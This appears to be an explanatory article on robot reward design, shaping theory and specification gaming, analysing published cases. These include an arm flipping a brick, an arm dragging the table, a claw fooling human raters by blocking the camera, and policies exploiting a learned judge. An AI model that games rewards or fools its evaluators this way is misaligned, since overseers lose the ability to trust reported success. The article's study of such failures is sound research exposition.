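Engineers can also change the workplace instead of the robot. If a fixture presents every peg by its end, the robot does not need to drop the peg and pick it up again. A fixture is probably the better choice for a factory that makes the same product for years. Learning is more useful when parts arrive in a jumble or the product changes often.

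Many systems combine the two approaches. Yin and colleagues describe systems in which a planner moves the arm through free space and reinforcement learning takes over only for the stages with contact. The robot then has much less to explore, but they object that this makes the system more complicated and its behaviour less smooth and adaptable. The designer also decides in advance which stages need contact, so the robot has less room to discover, for example, that it should put a part down halfway.

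### A reward for lifting a brick

With dense rewards, the robot still learns its own movements, but the designer has to define what counts as progress. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, gave a simulated arm 7.5 seconds to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The arm learned nothing when it was rewarded only for a finished stack. They eventually settled on a reward that rises in stages.

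| Situation | Reward at each step |
|---|---|
| Gripper near the first brick | Up to 0.125 |
| First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Gripper holding the first brick and bringing it towards the second | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Bricks stacked | 1 |

The arm needed all of these rewards. With rewards for only grasping and stacking, it slowly learned to grasp. Adding a reward for reaching the brick made it learn to grasp sooner, but it still didn't learn to stack. With all the rewards it learned the whole task, and Popov and colleagues report a 95.5% success rate over 1,000 random starts.

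Some of their earlier versions failed in unexpected ways. In the best-known case, the arm flipped the brick over instead of picking it up. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) explain in *Specification gaming* that the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face. When a brick is upside down, its bottom face is on top, so the arm could raise that face without lifting the brick off the table. Popov and colleagues describe the same mistake as a grasping reward with the wrong reference point. They had reasoned that a brick could be that high only if the arm was holding it, which is true for some points on a brick but not for its bottom face.

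Krakovna and colleagues point out that a fuller description would also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. These conditions are obvious once someone has seen the flip, but easy to forget beforehand because people rarely think of turning the brick over.

In another version, the arm picked up the brick but did not stack it, because it would have stopped receiving the grasping reward before it started receiving the stacking reward. The flipped brick came from a reward that measured the wrong thing, but this failure could occur even if every reward measured the right thing. With the final values, a stacked brick earns at least twice as much per step as a held one, so an arm that can stack reliably earns more by stacking. An arm that usually drops the brick while trying earns more by holding it, so it never practises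 stacking. In a third version, the rewards for reaching and grasping led to a grip that was useless for stacking.

Popov and colleagues also did without the intermediate rewards. They started episodes at random points along the movements of a controller that could already do the task, and rewarded only a finished stack. Every run succeeded within a million steps, compared with just under ten million for learning from scratch with the full dense reward. The saving is smaller than it looks because someone had to train the controller first.

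Even an experienced designer may not know how much to reward an intermediate step. In *Efficient learning of goal-oriented push-grasping synergy in clutter*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2021) trained a robot to fetch one chosen object from a crowded table, where a push is useful only if it makes a later grasp possible. They note that hand-made rewards for pushing can take many rounds of tuning, so they trained a second network to predict whether a grasp would work. The robot receives a reward of 0.5 for a push that clears space around the object and raises the prediction by enough, and −0.5 for a push that clears no space. The designer no longer has to describe a good push, but has still decided that pushing is only preparation for grasping.

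### When waiting pays more than finishing

Even a dense reward that measures exactly what its designer intended can make it a mistake to finish quickly. Suppose an assembly robot can earn up to 0.01 per step for keeping its gripper close to the part, and up to 0.01 more for keeping the part at the right angle. Finishing earns 1 and ends the episode. The discount factor γ is 0.99, and an episode can last at most 375 steps. For simplicity, assume the robot earns both small rewards in full from the start.

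Hover until time runs out: 0.02 × (1 − 0.99³⁷⁵) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 1.95

Finish at step 100: 0.02 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) / (1 − 0.99) + 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.27 + 0.37 ≈ 1.63

The second figure is 1.63 rather than 1.64 because of rounding. By finishing at step 100, the robot gives up 275 steps of small rewards, which are worth more than the reward for finishing. The best plan is to wait beside the hole and finish on the last step, for a return of about 1.98. But a robot that spends its episodes waiting gets little practice at finishing and may never learn how.

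The weights can do harm even though each is only a hundredth of the reward for success, because hovering forever is worth 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2. If finishing earned more than 2, it would always be better to finish sooner. The harm also depends on success ending the episode. If the episode continued and the robot earned 1 at every step with the part in place, finishing at step 100 would be worth about 36, and the same small terms would do no harm.

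*Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives hovering near the target as an example of how a robot can exploit a dense reward in pick-and-place tasks. In an older example, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998, quoted in Klassen's 2016 *Policy invariance under reward transformations*) rewarded a bicycle-riding program for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away, so it rode in circles near the start and collected the reward on every lap.

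### Shaping that cancels out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of reward shaping that removes the profit from circling and hovering. The designer chooses a *potential* Φ, a function that gives each state a number. For example, Φ might be higher when the part is closer to its hole. When the robot moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

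F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The robot gains reward by moving to a better state and loses it again by moving back. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up these extra rewards over a whole episode. For an episode of three steps, the discounted sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). The same thing happens to every intermediate state in a longer episode. After N steps,

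shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The last term depends only on where the episode began, which the robot can't change. If Φ is zero at the end of the episode, the shaping adds the same amount to the return of every policy from a given start. The best policy therefore stays the best, and a nearly best policy stays nearly best.

In the hovering example, let Φ be 0 at the start and 1 beside the hole. The robot receives 0.99 when it reaches the hole. It then loses 0.01 for each step it waits, because 0.99 × 1 − 1 = −0.01, and loses 1 when the episode ends. With discounting, these add up to exactly zero, so the robot gains nothing by hovering. Finishing at step 100 gives a return of 0.37, the same as without shaping.

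The cancellation depends on using the same discount factor in F as in training, and on setting Φ to zero wherever an episode ends. Grześ stresses that this includes episodes that run out of time. In his counterexample, the robot can choose between two endings. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with zero potential, the last step earns 1,000γ for the first ending and 100 + 10γ for the second, so the ending with no reward earns more whenever γ is above about 0.1. With no discounting (γ = 1), the theorem also assumes that every policy eventually reaches a final state where no more reward is available.

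Ng and colleagues also prove that any other kind of added reward may change the best policy unless the task meets further conditions. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes last updated in 2025, explains that this proof relies on an assumption about which states can follow which, and that later work needed only a weaker one. A dense reward of another kind may still work, and Popov and colleagues settled on one.

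The theorem also doesn't cover how easily training will find the best policy. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for algorithms that estimate the value of each action, this kind of shaping affects learning in the same way as starting with better estimates. A potential can therefore affect which methods the robot tries first, and so which of two equally good ones it ends up using.

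Cancellation also has a drawback. Xu and colleagues (2026) point out that a robot that carries an object almost all the way and then drops it gets nearly the same return as one that never picked it up, so they add milestones that preserve credit for partial progress. Their claim that this formulation eliminates reward hacking "by construction" is too strong, because the theorem guarantees only that whatever policy was best under the original reward remains the best. If moving the table passes the success test, this kind of shaping doesn't make it any less attractive.

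### Sparse and dense rewards on the same tasks

Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward directly. Their dense version keeps the reward for success and adds one term for bringing the gripper close to the centre of the part and another for turning the part to its final angle. Neither term has the cancelling form.

| Training | Sparse reward | With dense terms |
|---|---|---|
| One policy for all 20 tasks, 64,000 simulations | 98.2% | 17.8% |
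| 20 separate policies, 64,000 simulations each | 81.4% | 78.3% |
| One policy, 256,000 simulations, guided choice of starts | 97.4% | 77.4% |
| One policy, 256,000 simulations, uniform choice of starts | 84.3% | 34.3% |

The 80-point gap in the first row is specific to training one policy on all the tasks with that many simulations. With separate policies, the gap is about three points. The shared policy recovers much of the loss when given four times as many simulations, but it remains 20 points behind.

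The dense terms also helped some of the separate policies far more than the averages show. With the sparse reward, the three policies for the smallest parts almost never succeeded. With the dense reward, the lowest success rate for any separate policy was 45.0%, for threading the M4 nut, one of those three tasks. The dense terms therefore helped the robot reach its first successes, which is what designers usually want from them.

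The dense rewards seem to have lowered performance on the other tasks. If the sparse policies scored close to zero on the three hard tasks, they must have averaged about 96% on the other 17. If the dense policies reached at least 45% on each of the hard tasks, they can have averaged no more than about 84% on the rest. This favours the sparse reward for a single task that is easy to start. If the task involves a tiny part that the robot can't pick up, the dense reward is favoured, unless the robot can learn from other tasks at the same time.

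Zhang and colleagues suggest that the dense terms favour different partial solutions for different shapes, while success means the same thing for every part. That would explain why shared training suffered most. Hovering could also have contributed, but they don't report it or give the discount factor needed to tell whether it would have earned more reward than succeeding. If hovering were the whole explanation, the separate policies should have hovered too, but they succeeded 78.3% of the time.

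The dense terms may also discourage some of the strategies that make the sparse policy interesting. A gripper that holds a peg by its middle is as close to the centre as it can get, but that grip prevents the peg from going in. If the robot lets go and takes hold near one end, it receives slightly less reward until the peg is in place. Nobody has tested how much this matters.

The comparison used only one pair of weights, both 0.01, which Zhang and colleagues took from the study by Yin and colleagues. They describe the weights as matching, although the formulas quoted earlier from that study use 0.1 and 0.05. The programs may scale rewards differently. The exact weights mattered little in that study, but Yin and colleagues trained a separate policy for each task. Tuning the weights for all 20 tasks together might narrow the gap, but it would require the extra work that a sparse reward is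 supposed to avoid.

An earlier test came out even worse for dense rewards. In the 2017 study of hindsight experience replay, Andrychowicz and colleagues replaced the sparse reward for pushing, sliding and pick-and-place with rewards of the form

r = λ|g − s|ᵖ − |g − s′|ᵖ

where g is the target, s and s′ are the object's positions before and after the action, and p is a power. With λ = 0, the robot loses reward in proportion to some power of the remaining distance. With λ = 1, it gains reward by reducing that distance. None of the versions they tried solved any of the three tasks, with or without hindsight. They also tried rescaling the distances, capping large ones, and adding a term to draw the gripper towards the object, and none of these led to successful training.

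"Hindsight Experience Replay" suggests two reasons why a shaped reward, based on the box's distance from the target, worked poorly. First, minimising distance throughout an episode is a different problem from getting the box within a few centimetres of the target by the end. Second, the shaped reward penalises clumsy pushes, so an arm that can't yet push accurately does better to leave the box alone, and in some runs it learned to do so.

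These were simple rewards based on distance, and Popov and colleagues had succeeded with a more elaborate one earlier the same year. Andrychowicz and colleagues accept that a good dense reward exists for every problem, but say that designing it may sometimes be almost as hard as programming the robot's movements directly.

### Surprises under a dense reward

A robot can also develop unplanned strategies when it gets a reward at every step. OpenAI trained a five-fingered robot hand in simulation to turn a block in its palm to a target orientation, and then ran the policy on a physical hand. A new target appeared after each success, until the hand dropped the block. At every step the reward was

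r = d_before − d_after

where d is the angle between the block's current orientation and the target. The hand earned 5 more for reaching a target and lost 20 for dropping the block. Turning the block away from the target costs as much as turning it back earns, apart from discounting, so the hand gains nothing by rocking the block to and fro.

The policy learned to pivot the block between two fingers, to let gravity help rotate it, and to reposition its fingers in turn while others held the block. Andrychowicz and colleagues write in their 2018 paper on the hand that they used no human demonstrations and did not reward any of these movements directly.

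This was possible because the reward measured only the block. It came at every step but contained no term for where the fingers should be or which of them should hold the block. The brick-stacking reward included separate terms for reaching and lifting, so it described much of the method as well as the result. A designer who wants to leave room for new strategies therefore has to consider what each term measures as well as how often the robot receives it. Even a term for the gripper's position may leave the robot considerable freedom, as when Yin and colleagues' robot flipped the drawer instead of grasping it.

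Most of the hand's movements were new to the policy but already known to roboticists, who had described finger pivoting and the use of gravity in other work. So these movements are better evidence that a dense reward can leave the choice of method to the policy than that the designers were surprised. The policy's choice of fingers is more likely to have surprised them. For precise grips it tended to use the little finger, where a person would use the index or middle finger. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest that this is because the robot's little finger has an extra joint movement that makes it more dexterous than the others.

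## When is an unexpected strategy a failure of the specification?

The arm that moved the table was working on FetchPush, the block-pushing task. In 2018, J. Chopra reported the behavior as issue 920 in the public code repository for Gym, the OpenAI software that included the task. The one-sentence entry in *Specification Gaming Examples*, a list by Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind, describes the arm as trained with hindsight experience replay.

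Moving the table works because the target's coordinates are fixed relative to the simulated room, so they stay the same when the table moves. Friction carries the block along with the table. An arm that drags the table 10 cm to the left moves the block about as far with it, which may be enough to pass the success test.

The designers had evidently assumed that the table would stay still. This assumption is easy to leave unstated, since nobody who pushes a small block across a real table expects the table to slide.

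The list doesn't describe the fault in the simulator or how it was repaired. The simplest repair would be to fix the table to the floor. A designer could also leave it loose and count any episode in which it moves as a failure. Measuring the target from a corner of the table would keep the arm from bringing the block closer to the target by moving the table and block together, but the arm could still pass by jerking the table out from under the block, as in the tablecloth trick.

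### The same search finds both

Krakovna and colleagues argue that the same process produces both welcome inventions and specification gaming. Training reinforces whatever behavior scores well, and the task specification determines whether an unexpected, high-scoring strategy is also a good result. They use "specification" to include the training environment and any auxiliary rewards as well as the main reward.

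Their example of a welcome surprise is Move 37, which astonished expert players when the Go program AlphaGo played it against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The rules of Go define winning completely, so a win that comes from a strange move is still a win. In FetchPush, a strategy can meet the specified goal without doing everything the designers wanted, because getting the block to the right coordinates is only part of what they wanted.

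Whether an unexpected strategy counts as a failure also depends on why someone is training the robot. Krakovna and colleagues note that a researcher testing a learning algorithm may be pleased when it finds a loophole, since that shows how well it searches. Someone who needs the blocks moved will be less pleased. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum from undesirable to desirable and acknowledge that there is no objective way to distinguish the two.

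*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) divides the undesirable cases into two groups. In the first, the reward is flawed, and the system scores well through legitimate moves that don't achieve the intended task, as when an arm flips a Lego brick instead of lifting it. In the second, the reward is reasonable, but a gap in the environment lets the system avoid the difficulty. The paper calls the boundary between the two "necessarily fuzzy" because the reward and the environment jointly specify the task.

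One case from Dharna and colleagues shows how blurry the line is between a gap in the environment and a faulty reward. Researchers trained teams of simulated soldiers to win small battles in the video game StarCraft II, without any reward for partial progress. The soldiers learned to run out of the area in which the trained policies controlled them. The game's built-in program then took over and fought competently for them. Dharna and colleagues count this as a gap in the environment because the researchers fixed it by changing the boundary so that the built-in program could no longer take over. They add that they would have classed the same behaviour as a faulty reward if the researchers had penalised the soldiers for leaving.

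The moved table can go in either group for the same reason. Designers can repair the environment by fastening the table to the floor, or repair the reward by counting any episode in which the table moves as a failure. The distinction helps them choose a repair, but not decide whether a strategy needs one.

### Would the designer accept the whole episode?

A simpler test is to show the designer the whole episode and ask whether they would accept it as a way of doing the job.

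Moving the table is almost certainly a failure of the specification, because the task exists to study pushing and the arm didn't push the block. In a real workshop, dragging the table would also disturb everything else on it.

The assembly arm's strategy of dropping the peg and picking it up by a better end is acceptable, because Zhang and colleagues wanted the peg in the hole and it ends up there. This takes a little extra time, and the short fall doesn't damage a steel peg. A designer working with glass rods might object to the same movement because the rods could break.

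The strategy SimpleVLA-RL learned of pushing a can towards a pot is harder to judge. Li and colleagues, who designed the experiment, presented the behaviour as a discovery, so they did accept it. They had little reason to object in the simulation, because pushing the can to the right position achieves the task's purpose, unless the word "place" in some of the instructions meant that the robot had to lift the object.

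In a kitchen, the answer could change from one can to the next. Pushing a sealed can across a steel worktop is fine, but pushing an open one may spill it. A gritty can may scratch a worktop made of soft wood or polished stone. If a wine glass stands between the can and the pot, the robot needs to lift the can or go around the glass. The success test uses none of these facts, so the same push earns a reward of 1 in every case.

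Some of the relevant facts are not even visible. A drinks can is about 6.6 cm across and 12 cm tall. If a robot pushes it slowly at height h, and the friction coefficient between can and worktop is μ, the can tips over instead of sliding when

h > width / (2μ)

With a friction coefficient of 0.4, the can tips if pushed above a height of about 8 cm, so a push near the middle slides it and a push near the top knocks it over. With a coefficient of 0.8, the limit falls to about 4 cm, and a push at the middle knocks it over too. A push that a designer approved after watching it on one worktop could therefore knock the can over on another.

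This also suggests a better fix than banning pushes. If the designer prefers carrying because pushing might spill the contents, the success test can require the can to stay within a few degrees of upright throughout the episode. The robot could still pass by pushing the can low and gently, but it would fail if it tilted the can too far while carrying it.

Reviewing the whole episode does not always settle whether the specification failed. Two designers may disagree, and a recording may not show a strained joint or a hairline crack. A policy can also learn to look successful to the person watching without succeeding. One simulated claw did this by moving between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp.

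### A gripper that was not supposed to open

There is no single answer to this question in the case of a robot arm that had to move a box after experimenters had deliberately disabled its gripper. *Specification Gaming Examples* reports that the arm found a way to hit the box that forced the gripper open. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) explains that the arm could then hold the box and carry it around. The experimenters had expected it only to push the box in limited ways.

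This arm's controllers came from evolutionary search, not reinforcement learning. Evolutionary search randomly changes copies of existing controllers and keeps the useful ones. The case is evidence about what search in general can find, but weaker evidence about the training methods described earlier.

The original 2015 experiment, by Ecarlat and colleagues, aimed to produce a high diversity of object manipulations, as the paper's title states, so forcing the gripper open was a welcome result. If an engineer had instead disabled the gripper to protect a damaged motor, the same blow would have defeated the purpose of disabling it. FetchPush's designers also locked their robot's fingers, and a policy that pried them apart would raise the same question of whether the specification had failed.

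Researchers sometimes remove a constraint to see which behaviors it rules out. Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated humanoid whose walking task normally ends when its torso drops too low. Batra and colleagues removed that rule while searching for varied ways of moving. The humanoid fell over at once and learned to propel itself on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly touching the ground. This counts as a fall under the usual rule, but Batra and colleagues treated it as a result because they wanted to know which ways of moving were possible.

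### When a better score means a worse result

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) give a formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They compare two rewards for the same environment. One is the true reward, which captures everything the designer cares about, and the other is the proxy that the designer actually uses. Write J_true(π) and J_proxy(π) for the average return of a policy π under each. The pair is *hackable*, over some set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which

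J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

In words, changing from π to π′ improves the score and makes the real result worse.

The table is a simple case. Let the proxy be 1 if the block reaches its target, and let the true reward be 1 only if the table also stays still. With invented success rates:

| Policy | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Push the block | 0.70 | 0.70 |
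| Move the table | 0.95 | 0 |

Training on the proxy favours moving the table.

A success-or-failure reward can favor the wrong method when the right one is slightly less reliable. Suppose that carrying an open can to the pot always works, and that pushing it there always succeeds but spills it. Both methods then score 1 on the proxy, so they tie. If the robot instead fumbles one carry in a hundred, carrying scores 0.99 on both rewards, while pushing still scores 1 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward. The two methods are now a hackable pair, because pushing scores higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward.

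That reasoning is close to the intuition behind their main theorem. If a robot can use any policy, including policies that mix actions at random, a proxy and a true reward are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or at least one of them gives every policy the same score. A success test that omits something the designer cares about, and that the robot can affect, will usually meet neither condition.

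The theorem also applies to dense rewards. A sparse reward has fewer terms to get wrong, but it leaves out a great deal. Fixing the table to the floor helps because the table can then no longer move, so the test does not need to check its position.

The result is less discouraging for a designer who only has to choose among a few finished policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any finite set of policies that behave differently, there is always a useful, unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward. The proxy only has to avoid ranking a worse policy above a better one in that set, whereas training searches a far larger set.

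"Hackable" is a broader word than "gamed". It means that switching from one possible policy to another can raise the test score while making the real result worse, though training may never find such a switch. It also covers tests that are too strict. Suppose that a part works if it is within 2 mm of its place, but the test requires 1 mm. One policy gets within 1 mm in 80% of attempts and misses completely in the rest. Another gets within 1 mm in only 50% but within 2 mm in 95%. The first policy scores higher on the test, but the factory would prefer the second because more of its parts work. The test is therefore hackable, even though the first robot isn't cheating.

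### The right reward and the wrong aim

A robot can also learn the wrong thing from a correct reward. Suppose the pot is always to the left of the can during training. A policy that always moves the can left until it hits something will score as well as one that locates the pot. If the pot is then placed on the right, the first policy will move the can away from it.

*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when a policy keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for an aim that matched the reward only in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with a video game in which the character was rewarded for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the character often ran past it to the end.

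A designer can tell the two problems apart by running the success test on the bad episode. The test needs changing if the episode passes, as it does when the robot moves the table, but if the episode fails, as it does when the can moves away from the pot, the test was right and the training scenes need more variety. *Specification Gaming Examples* accordingly links to a separate list for cases of goal misgeneralisation. The distinction is less clear under the broad definition used by Krakovna and colleagues, which counts the training environment as part of the specification, so always putting the pot on the left is also a flaw in the specification.

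The pushed can ends up where the task required, and the reward correctly reflects that, so this does not look like goal misgeneralisation. Any objection to pushing the can must be about something the reward leaves out.

### Are these just ordinary bugs?

One explanation for the moved table is that a programmer forgot to fasten it down. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist known for his work on AI safety, took this view of such cases in a comment on Krakovna's list. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) quotes him as calling them "errors in specifying the objective, period". On this view, the learning algorithm worked correctly, and the designer can correct the error.

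This account places the fault correctly. Krakovna and colleagues likewise attribute specification gaming to the task description, not to a flaw in the algorithm. Finding the error before training exposes it is harder. As with the flipped brick, the condition "the table must stay still" is obvious only after the incident. Beforehand, a designer would have to pick it out from an enormous number of conditions that normally go unstated.

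Dharna and colleagues argue against blaming the designer. They write that experienced researchers have learned to expect loopholes in most reward functions, and should distrust a new one even after extensive testing. A case from the dungeon game NetHack supports this. The task was to find a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down, and the success test checked whether the Oracle appeared next to the player. Klissarov and colleagues' program passed this test in 40% of attempts, an unprecedented rate. It had learned to stay on the first level and eat a yellow mould that causes hallucinations, which make monsters change their appearance at every step. Sooner or later, one of them looked like the Oracle.

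Earlier algorithms had trained in the same environment without finding this trick. Klissarov and colleagues suspect that their algorithm explored more thoroughly because it received extra rewards based on a language model's judgement of progress. A loophole in a success test can therefore go unnoticed for years if only weaker learners are trained on it. Krakovna and colleagues argue more generally that a weaker algorithm may stay closer to the intended solution because it cannot find the intricate alternative.

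A loophole in a reward also differs from most software bugs in that it raises the score instead of causing a crash or a wrong answer. Jakob Foerster, one of the StarCraft researchers, recalls that the rewards were going up and the team thought training was going to plan. They discovered the problem when they watched the soldiers run away.

Repairs work, though they may uncover another problem. In a hide-and-seek game by Baker and colleagues, simulated players learned to grab a wall and run away with it forever. The researchers enclosed the playing area and penalised players for leaving it. Later, one team learned to ride on top of boxes and the other to push ramps out through the walls. Each team kept giving the other a reason to look for new tricks, so the process may be shorter for a single arm with one block. For FetchPush, fastening the table may well have been the only repair needed.

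Manheim accepts that specification gaming looked manageable in the simple systems of 2018 but expects it to become harder to manage as systems grow more complex. A reasonable way to test that prediction on robot arms would be to see whether designers keep finding new loopholes in the same task after several repairs, but most published cases stop at or before the first repair.

### What a collection of anecdotes can show

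The moved table is one well-documented case, which is enough to prove that a position-based success test can produce a strategy other than pushing.

The same case provides almost no evidence of how often the behavior occurs. *Specification Gaming Examples* invites readers to submit cases through an online form, and they submit surprising ones rather than runs in which the arm pushed its block as expected. No one has counted how many other FetchPush runs moved the table.

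The list's entries also vary in quality. Some cite research papers, while another cites a tweet about a robot vacuum cleaner that learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers on its back. An entry about a reappearing video-game key includes a note that this may be an intentional feature of the game. Repeated mentions of an example also add little evidence. Manheim mentions the moved table too, but he cites Krakovna's list and the same issue in the Gym repository, so there is still only one observation.

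Dharna and colleagues took more care over sources. Of their 26 anecdotes, which represent the work of more than 100 researchers, 16 are new accounts from the scientists involved. The rest come from interviews and publications, which the team sometimes checked with the people concerned. They mostly left out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. They also corrected a well-known story about GPT-4, a language model that hired a person to solve a puzzle that keeps bots off websites. Researchers had suggested hiring someone and supplied the account used to do it, but press reports presented the hiring as the model's own idea.

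They conclude that unexpected behaviour is "commonplace in modern AI". Their cases come from games, robotics, image processing and scientific research, which is good evidence that such behaviour is not confined to one field or method. But the 26 cases were chosen for being surprising, so they can't show that it is common in any of those fields.

For a robot in simulation, estimating how often the designer would reject a successful episode would be fairly easy. Someone could watch 300 successful episodes chosen at random and count the ones the designer would reject. If there were none, the true rate for that policy would probably be below about 1%, since a 1% rate would give only a 5% chance of finding none in 300 episodes. They would then have to repeat the count for policies trained from different random seeds.

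## What happens when a person or a trained model judges success?

A simulator stores the coordinates of every object, so a program can check whether a can is within 5 cm of its target. A physical robot has no such record, so a person or a trained network has to judge from camera images whether the can arrived, and both make mistakes. Even if the success test is exactly what the designer wants, such as "the middle drawer is open", a policy can fail the test and still earn the reward by producing scenes that the judge mistakes for success.

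*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour and finds that fast judges that need few resources tend to be less trustworthy. A rare mistake hardly matters when a judge ranks a fixed set of recordings, but during training a robot can find the behaviour that triggers the mistake and learn to repeat it. A judge that supplies a training reward therefore needs to have "no exploitable region".

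### The claw that seemed to grasp

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots on people's opinions instead of a written reward. A person watched two short clips and picked the one closer to the goal. A program then fitted a reward function to these choices, and the robot was trained by reinforcement learning to maximize it. As training went on, people compared more clips where the function's predictions were least certain. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took less than an hour of a person's time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward for the backflip by hand and got a less elegant flip.

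The claw mentioned earlier, a simulated robot hand, came from the same study. It hovered between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp, so on screen it seemed to be holding the object. Dharna and colleagues stress that the evaluators saw the scene from only one viewpoint, and in a flat picture a hand in front of an object can look much like a hand around it. The simulator had the object's coordinates, but the researchers kept them out of the reward to test whether human judgement could replace a programmed one.

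Krakovna and colleagues, writing for DeepMind, use the claw as an example of wrong human feedback. They distinguish this from a reward function that generalises badly from correct feedback. More comparisons can correct bad generalisation, because a person who sees the robot exploiting the function will rate that behaviour lower. But more comparisons of the claw from the same camera would probably have reinforced the mistake. The team that trained the robot instead added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge, which solved this particular problem.

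### How training finds the mistake

Suppose, with invented numbers, that honest grasping works in 30% of attempts and the judge always recognises whether it worked. In one other pose the hand holds nothing, but the judge passes it 90% of the time. If a share x of attempts use that pose, then

judged success = 0.3(1 − x) + 0.9x

true success = 0.3(1 − x)

| Attempts that use the pose | Judged success | True success |
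|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 30% |
| 10% | 36% | 27% |
| 50% | 60% | 15% |
| 100% | 90% | 0% |

Once a tenth of the attempts use the pose, the average judged success rate is 36%. A genuine attempt to grasp now scores below average, so training makes it less likely, even though grasping is the only method that ever works. An engineer who looks only at the judge's verdicts sees the success rate triple.

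The same flaw would do little harm to a robot that already grasped correctly 95% of the time, because actually grasping the object would earn more reward than the pose. The flaw is most dangerous early in training and on hard tasks.

Random mistakes are also much less harmful. Suppose the judge passes a fraction f of failures and rejects a fraction m of successes, whatever the robot did. A method with a true success rate of q then passes at a rate of

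f + (1 − f − m)q

A judge may wrongly pass some failures and wrongly reject some successes. If these two error rates are the same for every method and add up to less than 100%, a better method still has a higher pass rate. With both at 10%, a method that works 30% of the time passes 34% of the time, and one that works 90% of the time passes 82% of the time. Such errors only slow training, but errors that depend on what the robot does can lead it to learn a worse method.

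*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on language models, concludes that a policy can exploit a judge's systematic false positive only if it can reach whatever triggers the error. In one study it covers, training against a yes-or-no judge collapsed in five of ten runs, so luck probably played a part. Of the answers the judge wrongly accepted, 88% were empty.

### Opening the wrong drawer

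In September 2026, Wan and colleagues wrote that robotics still lacked a measurement of how a learned judge's score and the real result diverge during training. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provided one a month later. In its experiment, a simulated arm had to open the middle of three drawers when the upper drawer was already partly open. A trained network supplied the reward from camera images. Luo and colleagues separately recorded which drawer had really moved, using simulator data that the network never received.

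The network was Robometer, which takes a video and an instruction and estimates progress at each frame and the probability that the task is complete. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained it on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, including many failures. They also trained it to score videos paired with the wrong instruction at zero.

The table gives the percentage of attempts that opened the middle drawer and the percentage that failed but opened the upper one. The policies that ran on the physical arm had trained only in simulation.

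| Reward used in training | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, physical arm | Wrong drawer, physical arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's own record | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer, with the other drawers reset | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Training against Robometer improved true success but also increased wrong-drawer failures. In simulation these failures rose by 10.9 percentage points, slightly more than success did, and on the physical arm they nearly tripled. An engineer who tracked only true success would have missed the increase. Training on the simulator's own record raised success with little change in wrong-drawer failures.

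The average scores explain this. Before training, Robometer gave successful attempts 0.64, wrong-drawer attempts 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32. With the penalty for drifting from the original policy described earlier, the best policy gives each possible episode a probability proportional to

original probability × e^(score/β)

When training is gentle (large β), an outcome becomes more common if it scores above the average of the attempts it can replace, even if success scores higher. Most early attempts opened nothing and scored about 0.18, and training replaced some of them with successes and others with attempts that opened the wrong drawer.

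The usual accuracy check does not reveal the problem because most of the failures it includes are easy to recognize. A randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure was opening the wrong drawer. Robometer's scores seem to reflect the instruction to open a drawer but hardly depend on which drawer it names. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, attempts that opened the middle one still scored higher.

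Another version of the experiment left the network that generates the movements unchanged and trained only the choice among 24 fixed random inputs to it. True successes fell in all five runs, though in some by too little to rule out chance. In one run, tested on 32 episodes, the average score rose by 0.42, but the robot opened the wrong drawer 24 more times and succeeded nine fewer times.

Luo and colleagues propose a check before training, in which someone labels a few hundred attempts by the starting policy and compares the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they compete with. The check correctly predicted the direction of change in all nine of their studies, and seven of the predictions were made before training. In one study, a robot had to stack a red cube and not its near-red neighbour, and wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in the one arrangement they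 had flagged. Labelling 512 attempts is tedious, but that is only about a tenth of the 5,040 attempts in a single training run.

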